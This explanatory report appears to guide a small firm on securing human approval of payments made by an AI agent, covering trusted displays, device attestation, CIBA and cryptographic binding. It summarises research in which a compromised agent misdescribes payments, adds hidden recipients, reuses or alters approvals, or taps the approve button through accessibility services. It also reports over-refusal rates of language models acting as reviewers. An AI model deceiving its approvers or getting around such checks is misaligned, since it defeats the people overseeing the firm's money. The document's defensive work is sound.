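The security key may be the most surprising failure, because it stores its key securely and requires a physical touch. But the person has to rely on the computer to show what the touch will approve. A code from an app has a similar problem because it isn't tied to a specific payment.

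Push-approval apps such as Duo come much closer. The classification assumes that Duo's screen and input can be trusted, that the payment service requires a fingerprint or face scan, and that the service has turned off fallbacks such as text messages. But Duo tells the service only whether the person allowed or denied the request. Without evidence about the key, the service can't verify whose device answered. If the service trusted Duo to verify the key, show the exact text and report the answer honestly, the Android version could provide strong protection. The rating therefore depends partly on whom the service is willing to trust. A bank that publishes its own approval app can verify these things itself.

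The hardware wallets' rating is based on what the devices could do. To approve the firm's payments, a Ledger would need a custom app that shows each payment and signs it with the right key. The Talisman already shows the details on its own screen and signs after the user enters a PIN on its keypad. It resembles the handheld readers that some German and Austrian banks use for transaction signing.

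Countersign's creators rated their own app, so an independent assessment would be useful. They have published its code, which makes one possible.

### What a phone can prove about itself

Countersign uses an ordinary phone as the trusted device. The phone shows the payment, asks for a fingerprint or face scan, and signs exactly the text on the screen. A payment service can rely on the signature only if the app is genuine and the operating system is intact.

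Android and iOS can supply different parts of that evidence.

| What the payment service wants to know | Android | iOS |
|---|---|---|
| Is the approval app genuine? | Yes, through Google's Play Integrity service | Yes, through Apple's App Attest service |
| Is the operating system unmodified? | Yes, as of the phone's last start | No evidence, so the service has to assume it |
| Does every signature need a fingerprint or face scan? | Yes, and the key's certificate confirms it | Yes, but the service has to take the app's word for it |
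| How long could a later compromise go unnoticed? | Since the last restart | Since enrolment |

On Android, Countersign asks Google for a fresh assessment of the phone with every approval. But the phone checks its system software only at startup, so the assessment wouldn't reveal a later compromise. If the firm restarted the approval phone once a week, a compromise could go undetected for only about a week.

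Both versions rely on Google or Apple, so an outage at either would prevent new phones from enrolling. On Android, an outage could presumably delay approvals too.

Countersign also relies on the operating system to show the right payment. On Android it blocks other apps from drawing over the approval screen and checks that nothing covers it, while iOS doesn't allow such overlays. But neither system's secure hardware can verify what was on the screen when the person touched the sensor. If the operating system were compromised, a real fingerprint could approve a payment the person hadn't seen.

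Android once offered a better option on some phones from Android 9 onward. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes a prompt displayed directly by an isolated part of the processor, so that the approval was meant to remain reliable even if someone had compromised the rest of the operating system. Android required phone makers to prevent the system kernel from changing the text, the person's input or the connection between them. The user confirmed by pressing a physical button twice, according to the guidelines in Android's *Accessibility*.

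The phone then signed the text the person had seen. Android's instructions for developers told the receiving service to check four things:

1. The signature is valid, and the key's certificate comes from a trusted source.
2. The certificate shows that the key can sign only after this kind of confirmation.
3. The confirmation belongs to a new request that the service hasn't already processed.
4. The text the person confirmed describes the right action.

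The fourth check was necessary because an app could attach data that never appeared on the screen. If the screen showed "Pay €480 to the new supplier" and the attached data contained a different account number, the person would have approved only the displayed text.

Breckenridge and colleagues report that Android has since deprecated Protected Confirmation. In a note accompanying the code change, Android's developers blamed high costs and low use. Phone makers had to write and maintain display code for each device, without a shared version to start from, and few app developers used the feature. Android's developers acknowledged that the common alternative, a key that requires the user to authenticate, is less secure. Protected Confirmation therefore seems to have failed for commercial reasons, and the need for it remains. Breckenridge and colleagues ask phone companies to bring back something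 equivalent.

### Agents on the same phone

The agent may control the phone that shows the confirmation. Phone agents commonly operate other apps through accessibility services, which Android provides for people who need help reading or using the screen. These services can read other apps' windows, tap buttons and enter text. If an agent has this permission, it could tap an "Approve" button on the same phone's touchscreen itself, so the button is not a trusted input.

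A fingerprint or face scan is safer because the sensor sends its reading to secure hardware instead of the operating system. In principle, Countersign could therefore share a phone with an agent. As long as the operating system worked correctly, the agent could read the request but couldn't change or approve it. The firm can avoid this heavy reliance on the operating system by approving payments on a phone with no agent on it. It should also turn off any feature that lets the agent's computer view or control that phone.

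Google is tightening access to accessibility services. Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026) describes a test version of Android in which Advanced Protection, an optional high-security mode, lets only apps that Android classifies as accessibility tools use these services. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* reports new warnings about apps that forward text messages or misuse accessibility services to cover the screen.

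Both changes should help, but if one of the firm's four people is blind and approves payments with a screen reader, blocking every accessibility service would exclude that person. A better rule is to allow the screen reader and keep the agent off the phone.

### Delivering the request

The payment service also needs a way to send the request to the phone without involving the agent. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies a standard method, CIBA, that lets a person approve on one device a request that arose on another. One intended use is for a shopper at a card terminal to approve the payment on a phone. The shopper doesn't control the terminal, much as the firm's staff don't fully control the agent.

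For the €480 payment, CIBA could work as follows:

1. The payment service sends a request directly to an identity provider, the company or system that verifies the firm's users. The request identifies the person who should decide and can suggest when it should expire.
2. The identity provider immediately returns a reference number.
3. The identity provider contacts the person's phone. The person authenticates there, and approves or refuses.
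4. The payment service receives the result.

The fourth step has three variants. In *poll* mode, the payment service repeatedly checks for an answer. In *ping* mode, the identity provider notifies the payment service that an answer is ready, and the service collects it. In *push* mode, the identity provider sends the answer itself. The choice affects efficiency more than safety. Ping suits the firm because a person may take hours to reply, and checking repeatedly before then would be useless.

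A CIBA request can include a *binding message*, which is meant to appear on both devices so the person can see that they belong to the same transaction. This comparison is of little use when the agent controls one of the screens, so the firm's message has to identify the payment on its own. However, the specification recommends keeping the message short and in plain characters, which leaves little room for details.

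The binding message is optional in the basic standard, but ConnectID (2026) requires it for sharing identity information and uses it to state the purpose of the request. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* adapts CIBA for financial data and other higher-risk uses, so it is a better starting point for a payment service than the basic standard.

CIBA also allows a *user code*, a secret that a request must include before the identity provider contacts the phone. The code can stop strangers from sending unwanted prompts, but it wouldn't restrain the agent if the firm gave the agent the code so that it could start requests on its own. The payment service should start the requests instead and limit their number.

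Kodathala and colleagues point out two further limits of CIBA. It gives the requester an access token (a digital pass) instead of the person's signature on the payment details, and those details come from the requester. An agent that sent the request could therefore describe the payment however it liked. CIBA can deliver the question to the right person, but it doesn't provide the trusted screen or signed approval that the payment needs.

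### Testing whether a second device helps

Kodathala and colleagues tested whether a phone protects better than a trusted display on the agent's own computer. They built nine approval modes into their research gateway, ASU, to compare designs without changing the rest of the system.

| Approval mode | What the approver does | What the mode lacks |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing | Any check by a person |
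| Chat | Answers "yes" in the agent's chat | Independence from the agent |
| Agent-written request | Approves the agent's description on a separate channel | Reliable text |
| Session approval | Approves a whole session with a passkey | A link to one action |
| One-time code | Passes on a code | A link to one action, and a signature |
| Transaction signing | Approves a signed amount and recipient | A view of the other details |
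| Trusted display on the agent's computer | Approves the full details | A second device and a signature |
| ASU | Approves the full details with a passkey on a phone | None of the properties under test |
| ASU without the agent's explanation | Does the same, without seeing the agent's text | None of the properties under test |

The researchers ran 27,108 scripted trials covering 28 variants of misbehavior by a compromised agent. Each trial started with a fresh gateway. They used a record of simulated transactions, rather than the agent's reports, to determine whether a harmful action had succeeded.

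They also used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides text in an agent's data to divert the agent from the user's task. This added 609 pairs, each combining an ordinary task with a planted one. The pairs drew on only 26 different planted tasks, so they provide less independent evidence than 609 unrelated pairs would.

Because the study had no human participants, software stood in for the approver in both sets of trials and followed one of five patterns:

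- It compared every detail perfectly.
- It read only the main details and sometimes missed a change.
- It approved 30% of requests without reading them.
- It became more likely to approve as requests accumulated.
- It believed whatever the agent wrote.

The researchers chose the error rates themselves, assuming, for example, that the second approver would miss a changed name in an email address 20% of the time but a plainly different domain only 5% of the time. In a separate experiment, 15 language models judged 34 prepared requests in three display formats, making 6,120 decisions in total. The models represented automated reviewers, so their answers don't show how people would behave.

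Using a second device had no measurable benefit. ASU on a phone and the trusted display on the agent's computer produced the same result in 137 of the 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver, and in every AgentDojo comparison. The three exceptions came from the "allow similar" option, which only the phone version offered. That option helped the approver that read the main details and hurt the one that often approved without reading.

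The trials don't show that the firm can move its approvals to the agent's computer, because they compromised the agent but never the computer's display. The display was assumed to be beyond the agent's reach, so both arrangements had what Breckenridge and colleagues call a trusted entity. An ordinary window on a computer isn't a trusted entity if the agent can install programs there or control the screen.

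The result suggests that the protection comes from isolation, not the number of devices. If a computer had a screen and a button that the agent couldn't reach, a phone might add little during the approval, though it would still provide a signature that the firm could show to its bank later. Kodathala and colleagues recommend a second device when the agent's computer may be compromised or someone else may need to verify the approval. Their trials can't show whether people read a request more carefully on a separate phone.

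### Enrolling the device

Enrolment determines whose approvals the payment service will accept. In ASU's formal analysis, most of the approval guarantees failed when the agent could enrol the first passkey. ASU therefore requires a one-time token, sent to the user through a separate channel, before a first passkey can be enrolled.

The firm should enrol its approvers before it gives the agent access to anything. They should enrol on their phones and keep setup codes off the agent's computer. An app that generates codes typically gets its permanent secret from a QR code on a computer screen. If the agent can read that screen, the app's codes are not independent of the agent, even for the first payment.

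An attested key shows that a device is genuine, but not who is holding it. The payment service must therefore link the device to a particular person, for instance through an identity check at a bank branch or a login on a computer the agent has never used. Breckenridge and colleagues do not include this link in their formal model, and they note that an approver could hand an enrolled device to someone else, which only a biometric check on every approval would prevent. The firm should decide whose fingerprints and faces each approval phone accepts, and avoid using a phone that several people can unlock.

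### Losing and replacing the device

Because the key can't be copied, the approver can't back it up in the usual way. If they lose their phone, the replacement normally needs a new key and a new enrolment. Countersign doesn't yet have a recovery procedure.

Many approval apps make it easier to replace a device by falling back on text messages, backup codes or a cloud backup, but this makes the system only as secure as its weakest fallback. For example, a payment service that requires a fingerprint on an attested phone but accepts a text message when the phone is missing is only as secure as text messages. Recovery should therefore require checks as strong as those for the original enrolment.

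The firm can make emergencies rarer by enrolling two approvers from the start. Suppose each is unreachable on one working day in ten because of holidays, illness or a broken phone. With one approver, nobody could approve payments on about 25 of 250 working days a year. With two whose absences are unrelated, this would happen on two or three days.

If one approver loses their phone, anyone at the firm should be able to suspend it immediately. The other approver can then handle new requests and confirm the replacement phone on their own device, while the payment service notifies all four people. If both phones are gone, someone has to prove their identity to the payment service again, preferably in person. Routine payments can continue in the meantime.

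### Cost, and a device for each size of payment

If its staff already have suitable phones, the firm can use an approval app without buying new hardware, but the payment service has to support the app. Countersign's core is about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each phone app. A payment company could manage that, but a small firm couldn't add it to someone else's service. To use a Ledger wallet, the firm would have to buy one and have it programmed for the purpose, while banks and other companies issue the Talisman to their own customers. The firm will probably choose a payment service first and then use the best device it supports.

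A better device protects other money in the account as well as the payment on its screen. An approval lets a payment exceed the firm's ordinary limits, so an agent that could produce approvals could make several such payments. If the firm had €45,000 in its account and kept €15,000 for wages, the agent could send out the remaining €30,000 in three payments of €10,000.

Suppose two dedicated devices cost the firm €50 a year in total. They would pay for themselves if they prevented a €30,000 loss that had more than a 1 in 600 chance of happening each year. If the existing channel could approve no more than €1,500 before someone noticed, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 30. The firm can therefore use a simpler device for small payments, as long as the payment service limits the total that device can approve.

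One possible arrangement for the firm is:

| Payment needing approval | Device | Most it may approve in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €500 | An approval app with a fingerprint or face scan, on a phone without an agent | €1,500 |
| More than €500, up to €3,000 | A phone app whose software and key the payment service has verified | €6,000 |
| More than €3,000, up to €10,000 | A dedicated device with its own screen, or two people using verified phone apps | Whatever the account holds above €15,000 |

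An app like Duo is acceptable in the first row, even though the payment service can't verify its key, because the monthly cap limits the possible loss. Requests to raise a limit or replace a device also belong in the last row.

If a payment service can confirm payments only with codes sent by text or email, the firm should set it to refuse any payment by the agent that needs confirmation. Someone at the firm can then make those payments from a device the agent doesn't use.

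The €480 payment falls in the first row. With two new suppliers a month, similar payments would total €960, which is €540 below the €1,500 cap. If the firm's bank already offers a suitable approval app, the firm doesn't have to buy anything to confirm this payment.

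## What the trusted display has to show

The agent can't control the approval phone, but it can still influence the decision if the payment service displays the agent's own text there. Someone who reads "routine packaging order, usual supplier" on the phone is approving the agent's description, which may not match the payment.

The payment service should generate the screen with ordinary code, from its stored copy of the payment. The agent's explanation should stay off the screen or appear separately, labeled as unverified.

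Kodathala and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 language models tested approved the email when given the agent's description, which mentioned only the boss, but refused when given a screen generated from the email's actual data, with both recipients in the heading.

### The screen for the €480 payment

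Suppose the new supplier is a packaging company called Nordhafen Verpackung GmbH, and Lena, one of the firm's four people, has entered an order for shipping boxes in the payment service. The supplier and the account number are made up. The table compares a good approval screen with a poor one.

| Part of the screen | Generated from the payment data | Poor version |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Pay 480.00 EUR to "Nordhafen Verpackung GmbH"? | Your purchasing agent needs a quick OK |
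| Why the payment stopped | Your firm has never paid this account. No limit exceeded. | (missing) |
| Amount | 480.00 EUR, one payment | 480 |
| Recipient | "Nordhafen Verpackung GmbH", according to the recipient's bank. The agent wrote "Nordhafen Packaging" (close match). | Nordhafen |
| Account | DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00 | Account ending in 3000 |
| Order | Shipping boxes, up to €500. Entered by Lena on 5 October. | The boxes you asked for |
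| Getting the money back | Instant transfer. The bank may not be able to recover it. | (missing) |
| What approval does | Pays this amount once. Does not add the supplier to your list. | "Allow similar payments", already ticked |
| Expires | Today, 18:00 | (missing) |
| Payment reference | "Invoice 1187" (text from the agent) | Invoice 1187 |
| Agent's explanation | Hidden. Tap to read. Not verified. | This is our usual supplier under a new name, and the discount ends at noon. |
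| Buttons | Refuse / Approve with fingerprint | Approve / Later |

The poor version would be inadequate even if the agent's explanation were true, because it would look the same for €480 and $480, and for any two accounts with the same short name and last four digits. It also has no button for refusing, so a person with doubts can only postpone the decision.

The order line lets the person compare the payment with what was ordered. In the tests by Kodathala and colleagues, the language models always saw the user's original request next to the action they had to judge. The firm's approver also needs to see the original request, and it must come from what a colleague entered rather than from the agent's account. If nobody has entered an order, the screen should show "No order on file".

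### Rules for drawing the screen

ASU follows six drawing rules, most of which also suit payments. Adapted for the firm and extended slightly, they become these requirements:

1. The screen lists every recipient. If a payment also sends a commission to a second account, both accounts appear in the heading, and the payment service checks each against the recipient list. If a batch doesn't fit on one screen, the service splits it into several requests.
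2. Each recipient's full identifier appears beside the name. AP2's sample approval screen shows a name that the merchant chose, although the mandate itself identifies the merchant by a separate identifier. Two merchants with the same name would therefore look identical.
3. The payment service formats the amount itself, from a number and a currency code. It shows the full sum that will leave the account, never a net figure after a credit or discount that the agent reports.
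4. Hidden characters become visible. Some characters take up space without showing anything, and others change the order in which text appears. The screen replaces them with a marker such as "[12 hidden characters]". It also shortens very long text and states how much is missing.
5. Text from the agent or the supplier can't pass for the payment service's own. A payment reference could read "Verified by your bank", for example. The screen puts such text in quotation marks, below a label that the payment service chose.
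6. Two different payments never produce the same screen. The service's developers can test this by generating pairs of payments that differ in one detail and comparing the results.
7. The screen gives every reason the payment stopped.
8. The screen doesn't change while someone is reading it. ASU never redraws a request that is already on display.

Existing agent software often leaves this work to the developers who build on it. Of the ten agent runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues audited, only OpenClaw came with an approval screen that makes hidden characters visible and limits the length of text. They read its code but did not run it.

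They also tested the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP lets a tool ask the user a question through a form, and the software kit they tested passed on the tool's text unchanged. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. MCP's specification already directs sensitive requests to a separate web page, so the firm should make sure its payment service doesn't use the form for payments.

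Few people will compare all 22 characters of an account number, so the screen should also show the result of the payment service's comparison. If an established supplier's account number has changed, the screen can show the old number above the new one and highlight the characters that differ.

### Results with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues used the AgentDojo benchmark to measure how much the display matters when an agent lies. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting a different, harmful action. The table shows the share of harmful actions that went through with two of the simulated approvers, one that compared every detail perfectly and one that believed whatever the agent wrote. It also lists the banking tasks separately.

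| What the approver saw | Compares screen with task: all tasks | Compares screen with task: banking | Believes the agent: all tasks | Believes the agent: banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 54% | 67% | 54% | 67% |
| Recipient and amount only | 5% | 1% | 18% | 16% |
| Full display with the agent's explanation | 3% | 0% | 54% | 67% |
| Full display without the explanation | 3% | 0% | 5% | 1% |

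The trusted display reduced the rate from 54% to 3% for the approver that compared the screen with the task. The remaining 3% were actions that the rules allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page, so no approval screen could have stopped them. The 3% is a best case, because no person compares every detail perfectly. In separate scripted trials, an approver that sometimes missed a changed detail let through 10% of misdescribed emails when it saw the trusted display, and all of them when it saw only the agent's description.

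The full display made no difference to the approver that believed the agent until the researchers removed the agent's explanation. The short display protected this approver better than the full display with the explanation (18% against 54%), because it contained none of the agent's text. If a payment service has time for only one improvement, it should remove the agent's text rather than add more detail.

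ASU's phone page collapses the agent's explanation by default, but the simulated approver used it anyway, so the trials can't show whether collapsing it is enough. For first payments, the firm would be safer leaving the explanation out. The approver can still ask the agent for its reasons elsewhere, and should independently check anything important in the answer.

### Language models as approvers

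Some products already let a language model decide whether an agent's action may proceed. When Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models in this role, the models refused 30% of harmful requests when given the agent's description and 98% when given the trusted display. Individual models refused at most 52% with the description and at least 90% with the display.

The improvement was largest where the agent had left something out. When a request had a hidden extra recipient, for instance, the models refused none of the requests when they judged from the description, which contained nothing suspicious, and all of them when they judged from the display. With the display, they did worst when it showed a wrong but plausible value, such as a look-alike domain or an account number with two digits swapped, but they still refused 88% of those requests.

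The trusted display also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, whereas they had refused none when given the agent's description. Most of these refusals occurred because the researchers had replaced the text of messages and files with placeholders to avoid using real content. The trusted display showed the placeholder, but the agent's description didn't mention it. Many models then objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the report the user wanted.

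The models gave this reason for 88 of their 103 mistaken refusals. Without those 88, the rate of mistaken refusals would have been about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the models' success with harmful requests, because the models mentioned one in only 81 of 1,348 correct refusals. Even if all 81 counted as misses, the models would have caught 92% of the harmful requests.

A payment screen can cause the same problem if it shows internal codes that mean nothing to the reader. A person can find "Invoice 1187" on paper, but a 36-character database key might only make them suspicious.

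Removing the agent's explanation from the trusted display changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model, so the models evidently relied on the payment data when they had it.

The firm could use a model to screen the routine payments that nobody reviews. The researchers spent $8.48 on more than 6,000 decisions, so checking 200 payments a month would cost about 30 cents. False alarms would cost more because a person has to review them. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the model would send four good payments a month to a person, which would cost about €2.40 at the firm's assumed €0.60 per request. At 16%, it would send 32, at a cost of about €19. Having a person review all 200 payments would prevent an expected loss of only about €6.40, so screening is worthwhile only near the lower rate.

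The real false-alarm rate could be lower still, because the researchers chose harmless requests that looked a little odd. But the model would need an order to compare each payment with, and the firm may not have one for every small purchase. The model should also only be able to stop payments, because if it could approve the €480 payment, the decision would no longer return to a person.

### How much to show

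A display that shows only the recipient and the amount is quick to read, but it can leave out details that matter. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with an agent that described its actions honestly and an approver that read the main details but sometimes missed a change. With this display, 20% of harmful actions went through, compared with 6% with the full display.

That difference probably overstates the benefit for bank transfers. It arose because the short display left out details such as an email's subject, text or extra recipients, most of which a transfer doesn't have. In the banking tasks, the approver that never missed a difference did almost as well with the short display as with the full one (1% against 0%).

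The recipient and amount don't always describe a payment completely. A single payment of €480 to a supplier and the first of twelve monthly ones look the same on a display that shows only those two details. The person also needs to know whether approval adds the supplier to the recipient list and whether the bank can recover the money.

Approvers may read a longer screen less carefully. The simulations don't measure this because the approver's chance of missing a detail in them is the same for any screen length. The good version of the €480 screen has a little over 100 words, which take about half a minute to read at an assumed 240 words a minute. The firm allows a minute for each request, so the approver has about half a minute left to check the order.

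The payment service can keep the first view short by showing only who gets the money, how much, how often, whether the payer can get it back, and why the payment stopped. The payment reference can go behind a "details" button. The order of the lines should depend on why the payment stopped. For the €480 payment, the new recipient comes first. If an ordinary €300 paper order would exceed the daily limit, the screen should start with the day's total and the payments that make it up.

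### Secure Payment Confirmation in the browser

A passkey signs data but doesn't display it, so the person sees only what the web page or app shows. The security proofs for ASU therefore have to assume that its own approval page is honest. Verbücheln's *Secure Payment Confirmation (W3C Standard)* (2025) describes the same problem with ordinary passkeys, where users don't know in detail what they are confirming.

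W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), from the organization that develops web standards, moves this display from the web page to the browser. The customer first registers a passkey with their bank. At checkout, the merchant passes the payee, the total and the means of payment to the browser. The browser shows them in its own window, which the merchant's page can't skip or change. If the customer agrees and authenticates, the signed result includes the details the browser displayed.

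However, the merchant supplies the details, so it could show the customer €1 and ask the bank for €100. The standard therefore requires the bank to compare, field by field, the signed details with the payment it expects. The bank can then detect the difference before it pays, whereas with an ordinary checkout page it has to trust that the merchant displayed the right amount.

Secure Payment Confirmation meets only some of the firm's requirements. It identifies the payee by a name, a web address or both, and has no field for an account number. If the merchant supplies only a name, two recipients with the same name will look alike. It therefore suits card purchases, where a web address can identify the shop, better than transfers to a new supplier. It also has no standard place to show why a payment stopped. A request expires after an hour at most, and the firm's approver may need longer.

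The browser must be one the agent doesn't operate. The standard defines a testing mode in which an automated browser skips the confirmation window and proceeds as if the customer had accepted.

Two details are worth copying even if the firm doesn't use the standard. W3C suggests that browsers ignore clicks for a moment after the window opens, so that a click meant for something else doesn't count as consent. It also recommends embedding the card's picture in the request, so that the signature covers the picture itself and not a link that could later lead to a different one.

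The standard is still unfinished. W3C announced in June 2023 that the standard had reached the Candidate Recommendation stage (W3C, 2023), and the July 2026 version was still at that stage. To advance, it needs two independent browser implementations that work with each other. Its notes on existing software refer to Chrome, so the firm can't assume that every browser supports it.

### Bybit and the cost of unreadable screens

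According to news summaries by index.vn, thieves stole about $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and the exchange's chief executive could not fully verify the transaction before he signed it. In *Clear Signing*, written for the Ethereum Foundation, Bruikman (2026) counts the theft among the losses from *blind signing*, or approving a transaction without being able to read what it does.

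A separate signing device isn't enough by itself, because its screen can be accurate and out of an attacker's reach and still show only a string of characters that few people can interpret. Wallet software has the same weakness. According to *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), wallet developers designed signing so that computers could verify it, and users rarely understand the operations they approve.

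The data in many blockchain payments are hard to read because they are instructions to a program called a smart contract. If a token has six decimal places, the contract records a payment of 480 tokens as 480,000,000. The recipient appears only as an address, and a short code stands for the action. A wallet needs further information to turn this into "Send 480 tokens".

Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* explains why two common ways of showing what a transaction will do are not enough. A wallet can simulate the transaction and show the predicted result, but a legitimate transfer to another blockchain may then look like a total loss. It can also use the contract's description of its functions, but a malicious contract can publish a misleading one.

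Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, propose a standard file, called a descriptor, that specifies how wallets should display a contract's transactions. For a simple token payment, it works as follows:

1. The wallet checks that the descriptor applies to this contract on this blockchain.
2. It matches the code in the transaction to an action and displays a plain label for it, such as "Send".
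3. It converts the raw number into an amount with the token's symbol.
4. It shows the recipient, with a trusted name in place of the address if one exists.

In the standard's example, showing the amount and recipient is recommended but not required. A descriptor can also supply a full sentence, such as "Send 480 tokens to Nordhafen", but if the wallet can't fill in one of the values, it must use the plain label "Send" instead. That isn't enough information to approve a payment, so the firm should require its display to always show both the amount and the full address.

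The person then depends on whoever wrote the descriptor. Anyone can submit one to a public registry, and Castillo and colleagues expect most to come from each application's own developers. Independent reviewers can vouch for a descriptor under a companion standard, ERC-8176, and each wallet decides whose reviews to trust, as Unchained reports. The agent must not be able to influence that decision.

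Participants in the standard's discussion thread, *EIP-7730*, disagree about what a wallet should do when reviewers withdraw their approval of a descriptor. One argues that the wallet can simply stop displaying the transaction in readable form. Another wants a separate status for descriptors removed as malicious. The separate status is better for the person approving the transaction, who should react differently to a contract nobody has described than to one whose description reviewers found to be malicious.

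Ledger introduced the idea in 2023 and transferred responsibility for it to the Ethereum Foundation in May 2026. Wallet makers such as Trezor and MetaMask also take part. But Ledger's devices show a transaction from another company's wallet in readable form only if that company has an agreement with Ledger and the smart contract has a descriptor. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* describes how hard it is to extend the system to millions of contracts and dozens of wallets. Neither Bruikman nor Ledger says what share of transactions users can now read.

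The format is also still changing. *ERC-7730* remains a draft, and its first version is already obsolete, although Ledger's *ERC-7730 quick reference* still listed that version in mid-2026 as the one Ledger's tools and the registry used. A wallet has to reject any descriptor written for a major version it doesn't support, so some transactions may stay unreadable even though someone has written descriptors for them.

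If the firm's agent pays in cryptocurrency, the payment service should refuse any payment that it can't display in readable form. Whatever the amount, a person who can't read a payment will rarely stop a wrong one, so asking them to confirm it mostly wastes their time.

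## Tying one approval to one payment

When the approver touches the fingerprint sensor, the approval should authorize only one payment of €480 to Nordhafen's account, made before 18:00. Otherwise, even if the screen showed the correct details, the amount or the account could change after the approver checked them and before the money leaves.

### The European rule on dynamic linking

European banks have had to bind approvals to payments since 2019. Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, ties the authentication code to the amount and payee, and requires the code that the bank accepts to match what the payer originally agreed to. The bank must also protect the amount, the payee and everything it displays to the payer from disclosure and tampering throughout the process. Article 4 lets it accept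 each code only once, as The Paypers explains. The UK's version of the rule, in the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*, also ties the code to the amount and payee.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a technique. The European Banking Authority has confirmed that the code need not be calculated on the payer's device, so a bank can comply by calculating the code itself and sending it by text message. Such a code gives little protection if the agent can read the message.

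The rule is looser for batches, where the code has to cover the total and the payees but not each payee's share. If someone approves €2,000 for four suppliers, the code would still be valid if €500 were moved from one supplier to another. The firm's payment service should also tie the code to each payee's amount.

The firm can also link the code to details beyond the required amount and payee, such as the number of payments, because Article 5 does not prohibit this.

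### Binding the €480 payment, step by step

The payment service starts by writing down the payment in a *canonical* form, which means that the same payment always produces exactly the same characters. For Nordhafen the record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Pay from | The firm's account number |
| Pay to | DE89370400440532013000 |
| Amount, in cents | 48000 |
| Currency | EUR |
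| Method | Instant transfer |
| Number of payments | 1 |
| Payment reference | Invoice 1187 |
| Change to the recipient list | None |
| Expires | 7 October 2026, 16:00 UTC (18:00 in central Europe) |

Blackburn and colleagues would add any fees, which matter if the sender and the recipient could each end up paying them.

The remaining steps are as follows.

1. **Hash.** A standard function, SHA-256, turns the record into a fingerprint of 64 characters. If the amount changes from 48000 to 49500, the fingerprint changes completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one.
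2. **One-time number.** The service combines the hash with the request's identifier and a random number that it never uses again. Two identical €480 orders therefore need two different signatures.
3. **Signature.** The phone shows the payment. After the fingerprint, the passkey signs the combination from the second step.
4. **Checks.** The service verifies the signature with the public key it stored when the approver enrolled. It also checks that the phone really asked for a fingerprint, that the request hasn't expired and that nobody has used the approval before.
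5. **Execution.** In one indivisible step the service marks the approval as used and starts the payment from its own stored record. Whatever the agent sends next has no effect on it.

The canonical form is easy to get slightly wrong. "480", "480.0" and "4.8e2" are the same number but produce three different hashes. Kodathala and colleagues found a similar problem in a Microsoft approval design, which otherwise did best among the outside designs they tested. The design wrote decimal numbers in the style of one programming language, so a checker written in another language would have calculated a different hash for three of five sample numbers. The mismatch would block a valid approval, leaving the firm with an order that nobody could pay, but it would not let a false approval through. Writing amounts in whole cents avoids the problem.

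The record must also have only one possible reading. ASU accepts at most one amount and one currency per request, never adds amounts together, and rejects any field it doesn't recognize. If it ignored unknown fields, the approver and the program that executes the payment could act on different information.

When one system collects the approval and another moves the money, the first can issue a short-lived digital pass that is valid for one payment at one destination system. ASU offers this as an option, and Blackburn and colleagues make it the normal route. The system that moves the money has to keep its own list of used passes, or the same pass could work twice.

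### How well existing approvals are bound

In ASU's scripted trials, Kodathala and colleagues waited until the simulated approver had agreed to an action, then changed its details, reused the approval, or changed which file an approved name referred to. All three tactics succeeded every time when the approval covered only a session, but none succeeded when it covered the action's full details.

With 20 trials for each combination, a result of zero mostly confirms that the software works as designed. An approval that doesn't identify a payment can be used for a different one, and binding prevents this. Binding doesn't help when the approver reads the screen badly. In a fourth test, the agent tried to extend an old permission to a new recipient. Most of the bound designs required a new approval, and the approver, which the researchers had programmed to miss some changes, granted it 20% of the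 time.

In the same team's audit of ten agent frameworks, eight approval mechanisms allowed a test of binding:

| Result | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Fully bound | OpenAI Agents SDK, the code approval in Microsoft's AutoGen, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) |
| Partly bound | Google ADK, which rejected mismatched approvals but relied on nobody altering its stored sessions |
| Not bound | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and the approval hook in CrewAI |

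Where binding failed, something other than the approver could still change the action after it was approved and before it ran. One test isn't enough to rule this out. An earlier report listed Agno versions up to 3.0.9 as affected, but the researchers found the same weakness in two later releases, including the newest.

Limits on reusing an approval were even weaker. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state of the agent also restored the approval, so the action could run twice. None of the frameworks produced a signed record that an outsider could check.

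A firm needn't choose its agent framework on this basis if its payment service ties each approval to one payment and keeps its own list of used approvals. A weak pause in the agent's software can then delay a payment or annoy the approver, but it can't redirect the €480. The audit matters most to firms that rely on the framework's pause because their payment service has no confirmation step.

Binding is also only half of what an approval needs. MCP passed this test, yet its forms showed identical requests for two different payments.

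### What the proofs establish, and their three assumptions

Trials cover only the cases someone thought of. Kodathala and colleagues therefore also modeled ASU in Tamarin, the program that Jiang and colleagues used on AP2, and assumed an agent that chooses every request, sees every reply and can send any message. For any number of sessions, Tamarin proved that:

- if a payment runs, a person approved that payment beforehand;
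- each approval leads to at most one payment;
- anyone who holds the approver's public key can verify that the approver's device signed exactly this record.

The first result depends on three assumptions. The approver must decide from the payment details, not the agent's explanation. Only the holder of the phone may enrol its first passkey. The page that requests the signature must show the same payment that it sends for signing.

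The researchers dropped each assumption in turn, and each time Tamarin found a way to break the guarantee. Of the other two results, single use requires none of the three assumptions, and the verifiable signature requires only the enrolment rule. So even if the approver believes a false explanation, the signature still identifies the real payment, and the firm can later find out what happened.

Weakened versions of the design show what each part contributes.

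| Change to the design | What fails |
|---|---|
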